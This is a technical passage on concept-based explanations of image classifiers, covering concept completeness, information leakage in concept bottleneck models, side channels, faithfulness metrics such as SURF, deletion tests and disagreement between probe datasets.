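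Suppose the invented room classifier faces a collection in which every room has tiles. Half the photographs show kitchens, each with a stove. A quarter show bathrooms with a bathtub, and a quarter show bathrooms with only a shower. A good network classifies them all correctly. If "stove" is left off the concept list, a bathtub still identifies a bathroom, but the other photographs all have the same scores, 1 for tiles and 0 for bathtub. The best option is to call those all kitchens, which gives 75% correct answers overall. The completeness score is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

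A concept list can include nine of a model's ten real reasons and still be useless for predicting what the model will do. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its $m$ concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Completeness is 1 when all $m$ concepts are on the list, but it falls to 0 if any one is missing, because the remaining concepts predict the answer no better than a coin toss.

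A high score doesn't guarantee that the list includes the network's real reason. If every stove in the data had an extractor hood above it, a list with "hood" instead of "stove" would score 1, even if the network ignored hoods. Schmalwasser and colleagues' random directions, which nearly matched the accuracy of the original network, would probably score well too. A low score is more useful in practice, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) treats it as a cue to label more concepts.

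Information theory offers a second definition. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept list $C$ is complete for inputs $X$ and answers $Y$ if

$$I(X;Y) \le I(C;Y),$$

so that the concepts tell us at least as much about the answer as the input does. In the room collection, a photograph settles a choice between two equally common answers, which is worth 1 bit. Tiles and bathtub are worth only about 0.31 bits. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that once we know the concepts, the input adds almost nothing. If the input determines the concepts, the two versions agree, because then

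$$I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(Y;X \mid C).$$

The last term is what the list leaves out, here about 0.69 bits.

Both conditions depend on the labels. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the usual list of 112 concepts for the CUB bird photographs is complete by construction, because every species has its own fixed profile of labels. Saralajew and colleagues identified far fewer species when they used the original labels for each photograph, so much of CUB's completeness seems to come from the majority vote that gave all photographs of a species the same labels.

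### When accuracy falls

A model that answers strictly from an incomplete concept list loses accuracy. Without "stove", the original weights give a 1-to-1 tie for both a tiled kitchen and a tiled shower room. Retraining the weights can't separate the two rooms, because the final classifier receives the same concept scores for both. Unless the model can decline to answer, its choice is arbitrary.

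Espinosa Zarlenga measured the loss of accuracy on CUB by keeping only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict CBM, with a final classifier trained on the true concept labels, named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed values reached 73.3%. This loss is a serious drawback, but a developer can see it by counting wrong answers, whereas the other two outcomes are harder to notice.

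### When the explanation names a substitute

A poor concept list doesn't make a network less accurate if the explanation is fitted after the network is finished. But if the list leaves out the real reason for an output, the explanation may name another concept instead. Abid and colleagues tested this in 2022 on networks in which they had planted flaws.

Their method explains a wrong answer by finding a small set of concepts to add or remove that would correct it. Let $b(x)$ be the activations for a misclassified image, $t$ the remaining layers of the network, and $\tilde c_i$ the direction for concept $i$. The method looks for weights $w_i$ that minimise

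$$L\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2.$$

The first term is small when the network gives the right answer $y$, and the two penalties keep the explanation short. Limits on the weights stop the method from adding a concept that the image already contains.

Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal. In each network's training photographs, one animal always appeared with the same object or setting. In one network's photographs, every dog appeared with a bed, and that network later recognised 86% of dogs with beds but only 46% of dogs without them. When "bed" was in the bank of 168 concepts, the method ranked it among the top three explanations for every mistake tested. Across all 20 networks, the object or setting paired with the animal ranked in the top three 95% of the time.

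They then removed the planted cause from the bank and averaged the rankings of the other concepts over 50 mistakes per network. Five of the 20 results are:

| Animal and planted cause | Top five concepts with the cause removed |
|---|---|
| Dog, bed | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dog, car | bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
| Dog, snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
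| Cat, mirror | inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |
| Elephant, building | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

Abid and colleagues see these substitutes as useful hints. That is fair for beds, since anyone who reads "sofa, bedclothes, headboard" may well think of a bed. In most of the 20 cases, at least one of the five concepts is plausibly related to the planted cause. However, hints are much easier to recognise when you already know the answer, and few people would guess buildings from "horse, cow, pedestal".

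The bigger risk is that a developer can't tell from the output that "sofa" is a substitute, because the list looks just like one the method returns when the true cause is available. A developer who took the list literally might collect more photographs of dogs away from sofas, and many of those dogs could still be on beds. Abid and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so we don't know how often people would make this mistake. The networks in the test were small by current standards, but a better network wouldn't help, because the method can't return a concept that isn't in its bank.

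### When the information leaks

A bottleneck model with a missing concept can sometimes keep its accuracy by hiding information in the scores it has. Suppose a developer trains the room classifier's extractor and final classifier together, without "stove", and lets the scores take any value. Training could then push the bathtub score slightly down for kitchens and slightly up for shower rooms:

| Photograph | Tiles score | Bathtub score | Kitchen total | Bathroom total |
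|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled kitchen | 1 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Tiled shower room | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Tiled bathroom with bathtub | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Every answer is now right, and concept accuracy is also perfect if a score above 0.5 counts as "present". But the "bathtub" score now carries information about the stove. The justification for "kitchen" is that there is no bathtub, which is equally true of the shower room. If a user notices that −0.3 is an odd score for an absent bathtub and changes it to 0, the totals are tied again.

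Researchers first demonstrated leakage in 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found it in models whose two parts had been trained together, and suggested training the extractor first, without reference to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that this isn't enough to prevent leakage. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no" and should have been no help with the task. They trained the extractor on these labels alone and then froze it. A second network that saw only the extractor's two scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

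This works because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, even when none of them is a 4. The two scores tracked the main direction in which the digit images vary, and that direction alone distinguished odd from even digits 86% of the time.

In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a concept really was missing. Three independent concepts recorded whether each of three numbers was positive, and the task was to say whether at least two were. The model had labels for only two of the concepts. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.999. The true values of two concepts allow at most 0.875, because when they disagree, the answer depends on the third. Each of the model's two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75,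 although the concepts were independent and a score that reflected only its own concept would have reached only 0.5.

Other early remedies also failed. Mahinpei and colleagues tried making the concept scores uncorrelated, but uncorrelated scores can still contain information about each other. Rounding each score to "yes" or "no" would remove the small differences in the room example, but the team found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could still capture a surprising amount about the digit images. Sinha and Zhang report that the team found more leakage from yes-or-no scores than from continuous ones, but Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the problems they observed to the flexibility of continuous scores.

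### Measuring and reducing leakage

More recent work tries to put a number on leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga summarises two measures from 2025, which compare a concept score $\hat C_i$ with the true concept $C_i$. There is leakage about another concept $C_j$, or about the answer $Y$, if

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \quad\text{or}\quad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the room example, knowing whether there is a bathtub gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the leaky bathtub score gives the full 1 bit. In real models, these quantities are hard to estimate because the scores are continuous and there may be many of them.

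*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. The leaky room classifier gets 100% where 75% should be the limit, so its leakage is 25 percentage points. A positive result is convincing evidence of leakage if we can work out the limit. A result of zero doesn't rule leakage out, because a model could gain accuracy from leakage and lose just as much through detection errors.

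*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* adds two tests that a developer can run without knowing the limit. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its answer, so a model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. The second replaces the model's own concept scores with the true values. If accuracy drops, the model was using something in its scores besides the concepts. With the leaky room classifier, kitchens and shower rooms would tie again, and if it broke the ties at random, its accuracy would drop from 100% to about 63%. The paper's own model, which accounts for dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage in either test.

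One remedy is to penalise the extra information directly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that standard training has an obvious gap: it requires each score to contain its concept, but never requires it to contain nothing else. They add a penalty on

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information that score $Z_j$ carries about the input beyond concept $C_j$. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the score towards 3 whenever the concept is present and towards −3 whenever it is absent. They also add random noise to the scores. Kitchens and shower rooms would then both get bathtub scores near −3, and the noise would blur whatever small difference remained. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes a related approach and limits how much information passes from the input to the concepts.

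If such a penalty works perfectly, though, it brings back the first problem. Without "stove" in its concept list, the room classifier can't exceed 75% accuracy unless it can identify kitchens from information outside the concepts.

### The case for side channels

Many developers therefore give the model a side channel of extra values, which are computed from the input and reach the final classifier without concept names. The language model Steerling-8B also has an unnamed channel. In the room example, the bathtub score could stay at 0 for a tiled kitchen while an unnamed value put "kitchen" ahead by 0.9. A justification that reported "unnamed: 0.9" would be incomplete, but less misleading than one that attributed the 0.9 to the absence of a bathtub.

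Espinosa Zarlenga makes the strongest case for accepting some leakage, whether through a side channel or through the scores. Concept lists in real use are nearly always incomplete, and people are unlikely to adopt a much less accurate model. He calls leakage "benign" if the unnamed part contains whatever the concepts leave out about the answer, and the information about each listed concept stays in that concept's own score. To encourage this, he trains the model to answer correctly when all the listed concepts have their true values.

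The CUB model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values was trained this way. It was about 26 percentage points more accurate than the strict CBM and detected the concepts almost as well, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two strict models shared when trained from different random starting points. Without the special training, only 2.0 were the same.

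These results show that a side channel needn't spoil the named concepts, but not how much of an answer those concepts explain, because 500 small weights can add up to a lot without any of them reaching the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either if its list is incomplete. That reply seems to confuse explaining the model's prediction with explaining the right answer. If a strict model has no leakage, the listed concepts account for everything it does, including its mistakes, even when they can't account for the right answer.

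### The case against side channels

A model can come to rely on an unnamed side channel even when its concepts would have been enough. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this reliance by replacing the channel's values with ones that don't depend on the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer then stays the same. If the room classifier handled shower rooms correctly only because of its side channel, replacing the channel's values would change a quarter of the answers and the score would be 75%. By the paper's formula, 1,000 test images are enough to estimate the score to within about 4 percentage points, although its worked example gives 2.

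Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient (adding two handwritten digits) and even when the models were flexible enough to do the sum from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for answers that changed when the channel was off. In one test, a linear model judged from photographs whether celebrities were young. The penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

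The penalty sometimes reduces accuracy more than this. On the digit sums, models that combined concepts in a simple way were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and inaccurate. A linear classifier can't express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so the channel may supply the combination instead. Heavy use of a side channel therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing. The score also counts only changed answers, so it doesn't detect a channel that raises the model's confidence from 51% to 99%.

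A side channel also doesn't guarantee that the named scores will stay free of information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score to their model to hold the missing third concept, but it didn't reliably capture that concept and sometimes contained information about the other two instead.

A side channel can also make user corrections less effective. The final classifier learns to combine the side channel's unnamed values with the extractor's usual concept scores, including its mistakes. When a user corrects a concept, the unnamed values don't change, so the classifier may receive a combination that wasn't in its training data. Leaked information can interfere with corrections even more when the input is unlike the training data, an effect called leakage poisoning.

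Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even when one of Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions holds exactly and the other holds as closely as you like. They also tested his training method on CUB, with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. Correcting all 50 concepts worked as intended, leaving the average error slightly lower than before any correction. But users rarely check 50 concepts. When Verghese and colleagues corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders, the average error rose above its starting level at some point in 91% of the orders. Corrections tended to do more harm when the list was less complete.

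Their remedy is to train the model on partial corrections. The model receives the true values of a random set of concepts, then of one more, and training penalises any increase in error from that last step. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's method, this cut the average worst increase in error by 93%, from an already small 0.0054 to 0.0004, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. But in 51% of the orders of correction, there was still a point at which the corrections had made the model slightly worse.

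## Can a concept be present in the input and still not be the reason?

The tiles named in an explanation can be present in the photograph even though the network recognised the kitchen by its refrigerator, as in the earlier example. Comparing the explanation with the photograph would not reveal this mistake, so researchers also have to test the network's computation.

### Present, decodable and used

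The statement "the output was 'kitchen' because of the tiles" can rest on three claims. The first is that the photograph contains tiles, which a person can check by looking. The second is that "tiles" can be decoded from the network's activations, which a researcher checks by training a small classifier, or probe, to predict tiles from them. The third, which is the one that matters for a justification, is that changing the network's representation of tiles would change the output. Checking this requires altering the activations and letting the network finish its computation.

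Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decoding with intervention in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps separate activations for each. This one computed its answer from an additional set of activations, the CLS token. Huang and Chang ran the network on an image with two shapes and an image with one, copied the activations at a single position and layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match the run they copied from.

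| Activations | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Patches with shapes, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

By the final layers, the patches contain the count but have little or no opportunity to pass it to the CLS token. An analyst who relied on probes would pick out these patches and overlook the middle-layer ones that affect the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with probes for truthfulness in language models.

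Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. A small effect from erasing a concept therefore doesn't prove that the concept was unimportant. A large effect shows that the output depends on the concept, but not how. If erasing "tiles" changes the output from "kitchen" to "bedroom", the tiles may have ruled out bedrooms without helping to distinguish kitchens from bathrooms.

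### How a complex surrogate hides an unfaithful explanation

Kumar and Ahuja test whether a reader could work out a network's output from an explanation. They study methods that automatically find concepts in trained image networks. For each possible output, such a method finds several directions in the activations, treats them as concepts, and gives each an importance. To score the explanation, researchers need a surrogate, a rule that computes outputs from the explanation alone.

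Two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues' method), use complex surrogates. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the network's activations from the concept scores and runs them through the network's final layer. ConceptSHAP's surrogate rebuilds the activations with an extra trained network, which had about a million parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's test. Users see only the concepts and their importances, so they can't repeat either calculation. Both surrogates also ignore the importances. If an explanation gave the stove an importance of 0.9 and the tiles 0.1, swapping the two numbers would leave its faithfulness score unchanged. This is acceptable for measuring how much information the concepts contain, but not for judging whether the displayed reasons lead to the answer.

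Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a plain sum. If $p_{i,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ in the explanation of output $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, the surrogate's total for that output is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}.$$

SURF has nothing to train, and a perfect score is possible. The network's final layer is itself linear, so apart from a constant, its total for output $i$ is the product of the activations $h$ and a weight vector $f_i$:

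$$h \cdot f_i = \lVert f_i \rVert \left( h \cdot \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i \rVert} \right).$$

This is already an explanation of the required form, with one direction per output and the length of $f_i$ as its importance.

SURF measures error in two ways. One is the average gap between the surrogate's totals and the network's across all classes. The other converts the totals into probabilities and takes half the sum of the gaps, which gives 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. Kumar and Ahuja report both because the first weights all classes equally, including the predicted one, while the second gives very little weight to classes the network rates as unlikely.

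They checked the measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The table gives the error in probabilities.

| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the final layer | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Right concepts, random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

Random importances get a perfect score with ICE's surrogate. With ConceptSHAP's surrogate, a completely random explanation scores well above an exact one, which gets 0.865. ConceptSHAP's extra network could in principle have reproduced the model's outputs from the exact explanation, so the 0.865 probably reflects failed training. With random concepts, the network presumably learned which values of each meaningless concept score go with which class, much as a final classifier can learn to use random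 directions.

The middle row also shows why matching the network's answer is a weak test. Even with random importances, SURF's sum picked the same class as the network 97.5% of the time.

### Why deletion tests mislead

Five of the seven earlier methods in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison use deletion tests instead of surrogates. The researcher deletes concepts in order of importance, for example by painting over a stove in grey, and records how quickly the network's performance drops. A fast drop supposedly means the explanation identified the real reasons.

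Nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept. The grey patch may leave the outline of a stove or hide part of the worktop, and setting an internal score to zero may leave some of the concept behind or disturb others. The altered image or activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training. The network's behaviour is unpredictable in such cases, so the fall in performance may be a reaction to the grey patch rather than to the missing concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers exploited this by changing how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its dependence on undesirable features for realistic ones.

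Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. That seems too strict, because surrogates, like completeness scores, can't distinguish a stove from an extractor hood that always appears with it, and telling the two apart requires changing one without the other.

A surrogate's score also depends on the inputs chosen for the test. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a simple surrogate agreed with its target model more closely on inputs far from the one it was meant to explain than on nearby ones. Most of the sampled inputs were far away, so the average score overstated how closely the surrogate agreed with the model near that input.

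### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven methods on a network that recognises objects in photographs, with five concepts per class. The last row below comes from their earlier check, which used one random concept per class, so it is only a rough baseline.

| Method | Error in totals | Error in probabilities | Same answer as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
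| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven methods had larger errors in the totals than the random explanation. Even the sparse autoencoder, the most faithful method, misplaced about a fifth of the probability.

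ICE, MCD and HU-MCD nearly always match the network's answer but get the other classes badly wrong. Kumar and Ahuja say this happens because most of the methods look for the concepts behind a class, such as "zebra", only in images that the network labels as that class. Concepts found in zebra images can give meaningless totals for a picture of a horse. Some methods also can't reproduce the network's totals without a remainder that has no interpretable meaning and that users don't see.

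The other two tasks gave similar results. When the network predicted facial attributes such as the presence of a beard, only ICE, MCD and the sparse autoencoder clearly beat chance. When it estimated people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, an error similar in size to the network's own error of 5.14 years. Finding more concepts doesn't reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, but CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved little or got worse on at least one measure.

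SURF arguably uses the importances in a way their designers never intended. ICE, for example, takes them from Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test, which wasn't designed to produce weights for a sum. Rescaling them might remove some of the error. But a user who sees a list of concepts and importances has to combine them somehow, and ICE offers no simpler rule. A more serious limitation is that SURF applies only to the network's final layer, because the path from earlier layers to the output isn't linear.

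### Beds without cats

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a researcher can test whether a concept matters by removing it from the sum that produces the prediction. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) used this test on MetaShift, a collection of photographs for testing whether models rely on coincidences. The test repeated an experiment from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022).

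Bénard and colleagues compared a standard CBM, whose final classifier is linear, with their own Hoeffding CBM, which replaces each concept's weight with a curve and adds up the values of the curves. Both models had to distinguish aeroplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards, using about ten concepts per class. Most beds in the training photographs appeared with cats, but those in the test photographs appeared with dogs. After training, they set the contribution of "cat" to zero without retraining.

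| Test accuracy | Linear CBM, before | Linear CBM, without "cat" | Hoeffding CBM, before | Hoeffding CBM, without "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| All five classes | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

Without the cat score, the linear CBM didn't recognise a single bed. The explanation "It's a bed because there is a cat" was therefore faithful, although it sounds so absurd that a developer might think the explanation was broken. The fault was in the model, and an explanation that listed pillows and left out the cat would have looked better but hidden that fault.

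The justification probably also misdescribed the photographs. The test photographs showed beds with dogs, yet the linear CBM recognised 78% of the beds with the help of its cat score. CLIP, which supplied the scores, presumably gave dogs or bedrooms fairly high cat scores.

The fall to 0% may exaggerate how much the model relied on pets. Few photographs score exactly zero for "cat", so removing that concept's positive contribution lowers the "bed" score on nearly every image, with or without an animal. Bénard and colleagues warn that removing concepts without retraining can leave a classifier badly calibrated. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds against misleading backgrounds, removing the background concepts cut the linear CBM's accuracy from 67.8% to 50%, or chance. Retraining it on the remaining bird concepts raised accuracy to 71.6%. So the removal test shows that a particular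 trained classifier depends on a concept, but not that the task requires it. The bed result was also extreme. Across six versions of the MetaShift test, removing such concepts lowered overall accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the linear CBM and 1.7 for the Hoeffding CBM.

A simulation by Bénard and colleagues shows how a linear classifier can come to depend on an irrelevant concept. The correct total $y$ depends only on concept $a$, and stays at zero until $a$ passes 0.5. An irrelevant concept $b$ happens to fall as $a$ rises:

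$$y = 10\max(0,\, a - 0.5), \qquad b = \max(0,\, 1 - 2a).$$

A straight line can't follow the bend in $y$, but the two concepts together can, because

$$y = 10a + 5b - 5$$

for every $a$ between 0 and 1. A linear classifier therefore has good reason to give $b$ a weight of 5. With some random noise added, $a$ alone explained about 80% of the variation in $y$, and adding $b$ raised this to 94%. The Hoeffding method can fit a bend directly, and gave $b$ almost no influence.

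An explanation that lists $b$ is faithful if the linear classifier is the model being explained, since changing $b$ changes the output. It is unfaithful if the classifier is a surrogate for a network that uses only $a$.

Irrelevant concepts can affect a model's predictions even when nobody has deliberately added a spurious correlation to the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the linear CBM's explanations included "fender" for "dog" and "gymnastic apparatus" for "truck". Removing 13 such concepts cut its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%.

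### Minimal sets of concepts

Removing one concept at a time can miss real reasons. If a photograph shows both a stove and a refrigerator, and either would be enough for the model to answer "kitchen", removing only one doesn't change the output, so both look unimportant. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests sets of concepts.

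An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient for the output. If those concepts remain, erasing any or all of the others on the list doesn't change the output, and no smaller part of the set is sufficient. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the output. In the kitchen example, "stove" and "refrigerator" are each an abductive explanation, and together they form a contrastive one.

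More formally, let $z$ be the activations for an image, $M$ the rest of the network and $k$ its output. A list $b$ has a 1 for each concept to keep and a 0 for each to erase. A set $X$ is sufficient if

$$M(\text{erase}(z, b)) = k \quad \text{for every } b \text{ with } b_j = 1 \text{ for all } j \in X.$$

Canizales and colleagues use CLIP to find a concept in an ordinary image network before erasing it. CLIP's text encoder turns phrases about the concept into a direction in CLIP's space, and a linear map translates the network's activations into that space. Their erasure method then makes the smallest change to the translated activations that brings the concept's score to zero while preserving the scores of the other listed concepts. A second linear map translates the changed activations back, and the network computes its output from them.

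An explanation that meets this definition holds for every combination of the other listed concepts, which a list of importances doesn't guarantee. But one image can have many such explanations. A search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image for cars that one network classified correctly, and an average of over 10,000 for lakes that another network mistook for pasture.

Checking every combination is impossible with a list of 300 concepts, so the search checks only the one where every concept outside the set is erased. This check is enough only if restoring erased concepts never changes the network's answer. Suppose a stove and a refrigerator each add 1.2 to the lead of "kitchen" over "bathroom", and a falsely detected bathtub subtracts 1.5. The full photograph gives "kitchen", with a lead of 0.9. The stove alone also gives "kitchen", so it passes the check. But the stove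 with the bathtub gives "bathroom", so the stove isn't sufficient. The true abductive explanation is the stove and the refrigerator together.

Canizales and colleagues tested this assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to explanations that had passed the quick check. The answer stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the network and the images. They regard these rates as support for the assumption in a probabilistic sense, but a set that fails nearly half the checks is hardly sufficient. Contrastive explanations are safer because the search erases the set and checks that the answer changes. But a search that shrinks a set by dropping one concept at a time may miss a much smaller set inside it.

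The guarantee also depends on concept detection in several ways:

- CLIP's direction for "stove" has to represent stoves.
- The linear maps have to preserve what the network uses. One alternative erasure method rebuilds the activations from a few concepts, and for one type of network this often changed the prediction before anything had been erased.
- Erasure has to remove the whole concept and nothing else, which Canizales and colleagues acknowledge it may not do. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to unrealistic activations applies here as well.
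- The concept list has to cover what matters. The main erasure method leaves in place any part of the activations that the listed concepts don't describe, so a "sufficient" set may be sufficient only in combination with something unnamed.

Some of the most widely shared explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of annual crops, and a combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships. Given the case of the beds and cats, sounding absurd isn't enough reason to dismiss them as errors. But the direction named "sausage" may represent the shape of a hull, and the formal guarantee for the direction doesn't cover the name.

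A CBM avoids much of this difficulty because its final classifier receives only the concept scores. Bénard and colleagues search for minimal sufficient sets in their Hoeffding CBM by calculating the worst effect that all the other scores could have, so they don't need to translate or erase activations. For one satellite image of a highway, the scores for ramps, bridges, lane markings and docks, four of the seven concepts in the highway total, determined the answer whatever the other scores were. This result is exact for the model's computation even if CLIP scored the image incorrectly, so a reader still has to check whether the image shows ramps.

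## Why do two justifications of the same output disagree?

If a stove and a refrigerator are each enough for a model to answer "kitchen", one analyst can name the stove, another can name the refrigerator, and both can be right. But analysts can also disagree because one drew an unlucky random sample or probed the network with unsuitable pictures. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contradictions within one explanation, between explanations of similar inputs, and between explanation methods.

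Contradictions inside one explanation often come from concepts that occur together. Suppose the room model's concept list contains both "worktop" and "counter", and every photograph has both or neither. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for "kitchen" then give the same totals as weights of 1.5 and −0.5. With the second pair, the worktop counts for a kitchen and the counter counts against it, even though they are the same thing. If the model is a CBM, it does compute its answer this way, so the explanation is faithful. If an analyst fitted the weights afterwards to imitate another network, both pairs fit the data equally well.

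Explanations of similar inputs can differ because the explanation method relies on random sampling. They can also differ because the model's behavior changes abruptly between the two inputs, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. Bove and colleagues add that the inputs people consider similar may differ from those the model treats as similar.

When two methods disagree about a single input, Bove and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the task of explanation itself. There is no agreed definition of a good explanation, so each method is built on its own, and even one method can give different results with different settings. An organisation can therefore also pick whichever explanation makes its decision look best.

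All the causes below can operate while the model stays exactly the same.

### Different example pictures

In an early study of the choice of probe dataset, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one network with two probe datasets. The network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k, with about 20,000 images, and Pascal, with about 10,000. Many researchers use them interchangeably because both belong to Broden.

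The simplest of the three methods was a linear classifier that predicted the network's answers from each image's true concept labels. The concepts with the largest weights served as the explanation.

| Network's answer | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
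| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Some of these differences may arise because the two datasets label different things, but their images also differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. A classifier fitted to Pascal can therefore learn a correlation in that dataset between dogs and the answer "cornfield", whether or not dogs affect the network's answer.

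The second method, NetDissect, names individual neurons. It finds where in the images a neuron responds and picks the concept whose outlines overlap most with those places. Of 123 neurons that got a name from both datasets, 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A pre-publication version of the supplement, which counts 69 conflicting neurons, reports that only 7 of them responded strongly to both concepts, so most of the conflicts don't come from neurons that respond strongly to both.

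The results for one neuron are more worrying than the totals. With Pascal, the neuron was named "bicycle", with an overlap of 0.201 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ADE20k, its overlap with bicycles was only 0.018, so it was named "washer", with an overlap of 0.043, just above the cut-off of 0.04. The name "bicycle" describes the neuron's behaviour on Pascal's bicycles but not on ADE20k's, and "washer" hardly describes its behaviour at all.

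Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted CAVs for 32 reasonably common concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.1 (the paper prints both 0.078 and 0.087). This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because an extractor that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on randomly flipped labels was also almost at right angles to the true direction, yet 98% accurate. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors themselves, so we don't know how often the two would have led to different conclusions about the network's reasons.

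The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and their supplement describes a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original answers. The new layer matched 75.7% of those answers with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and its own bird dataset, the match was 89.3%.

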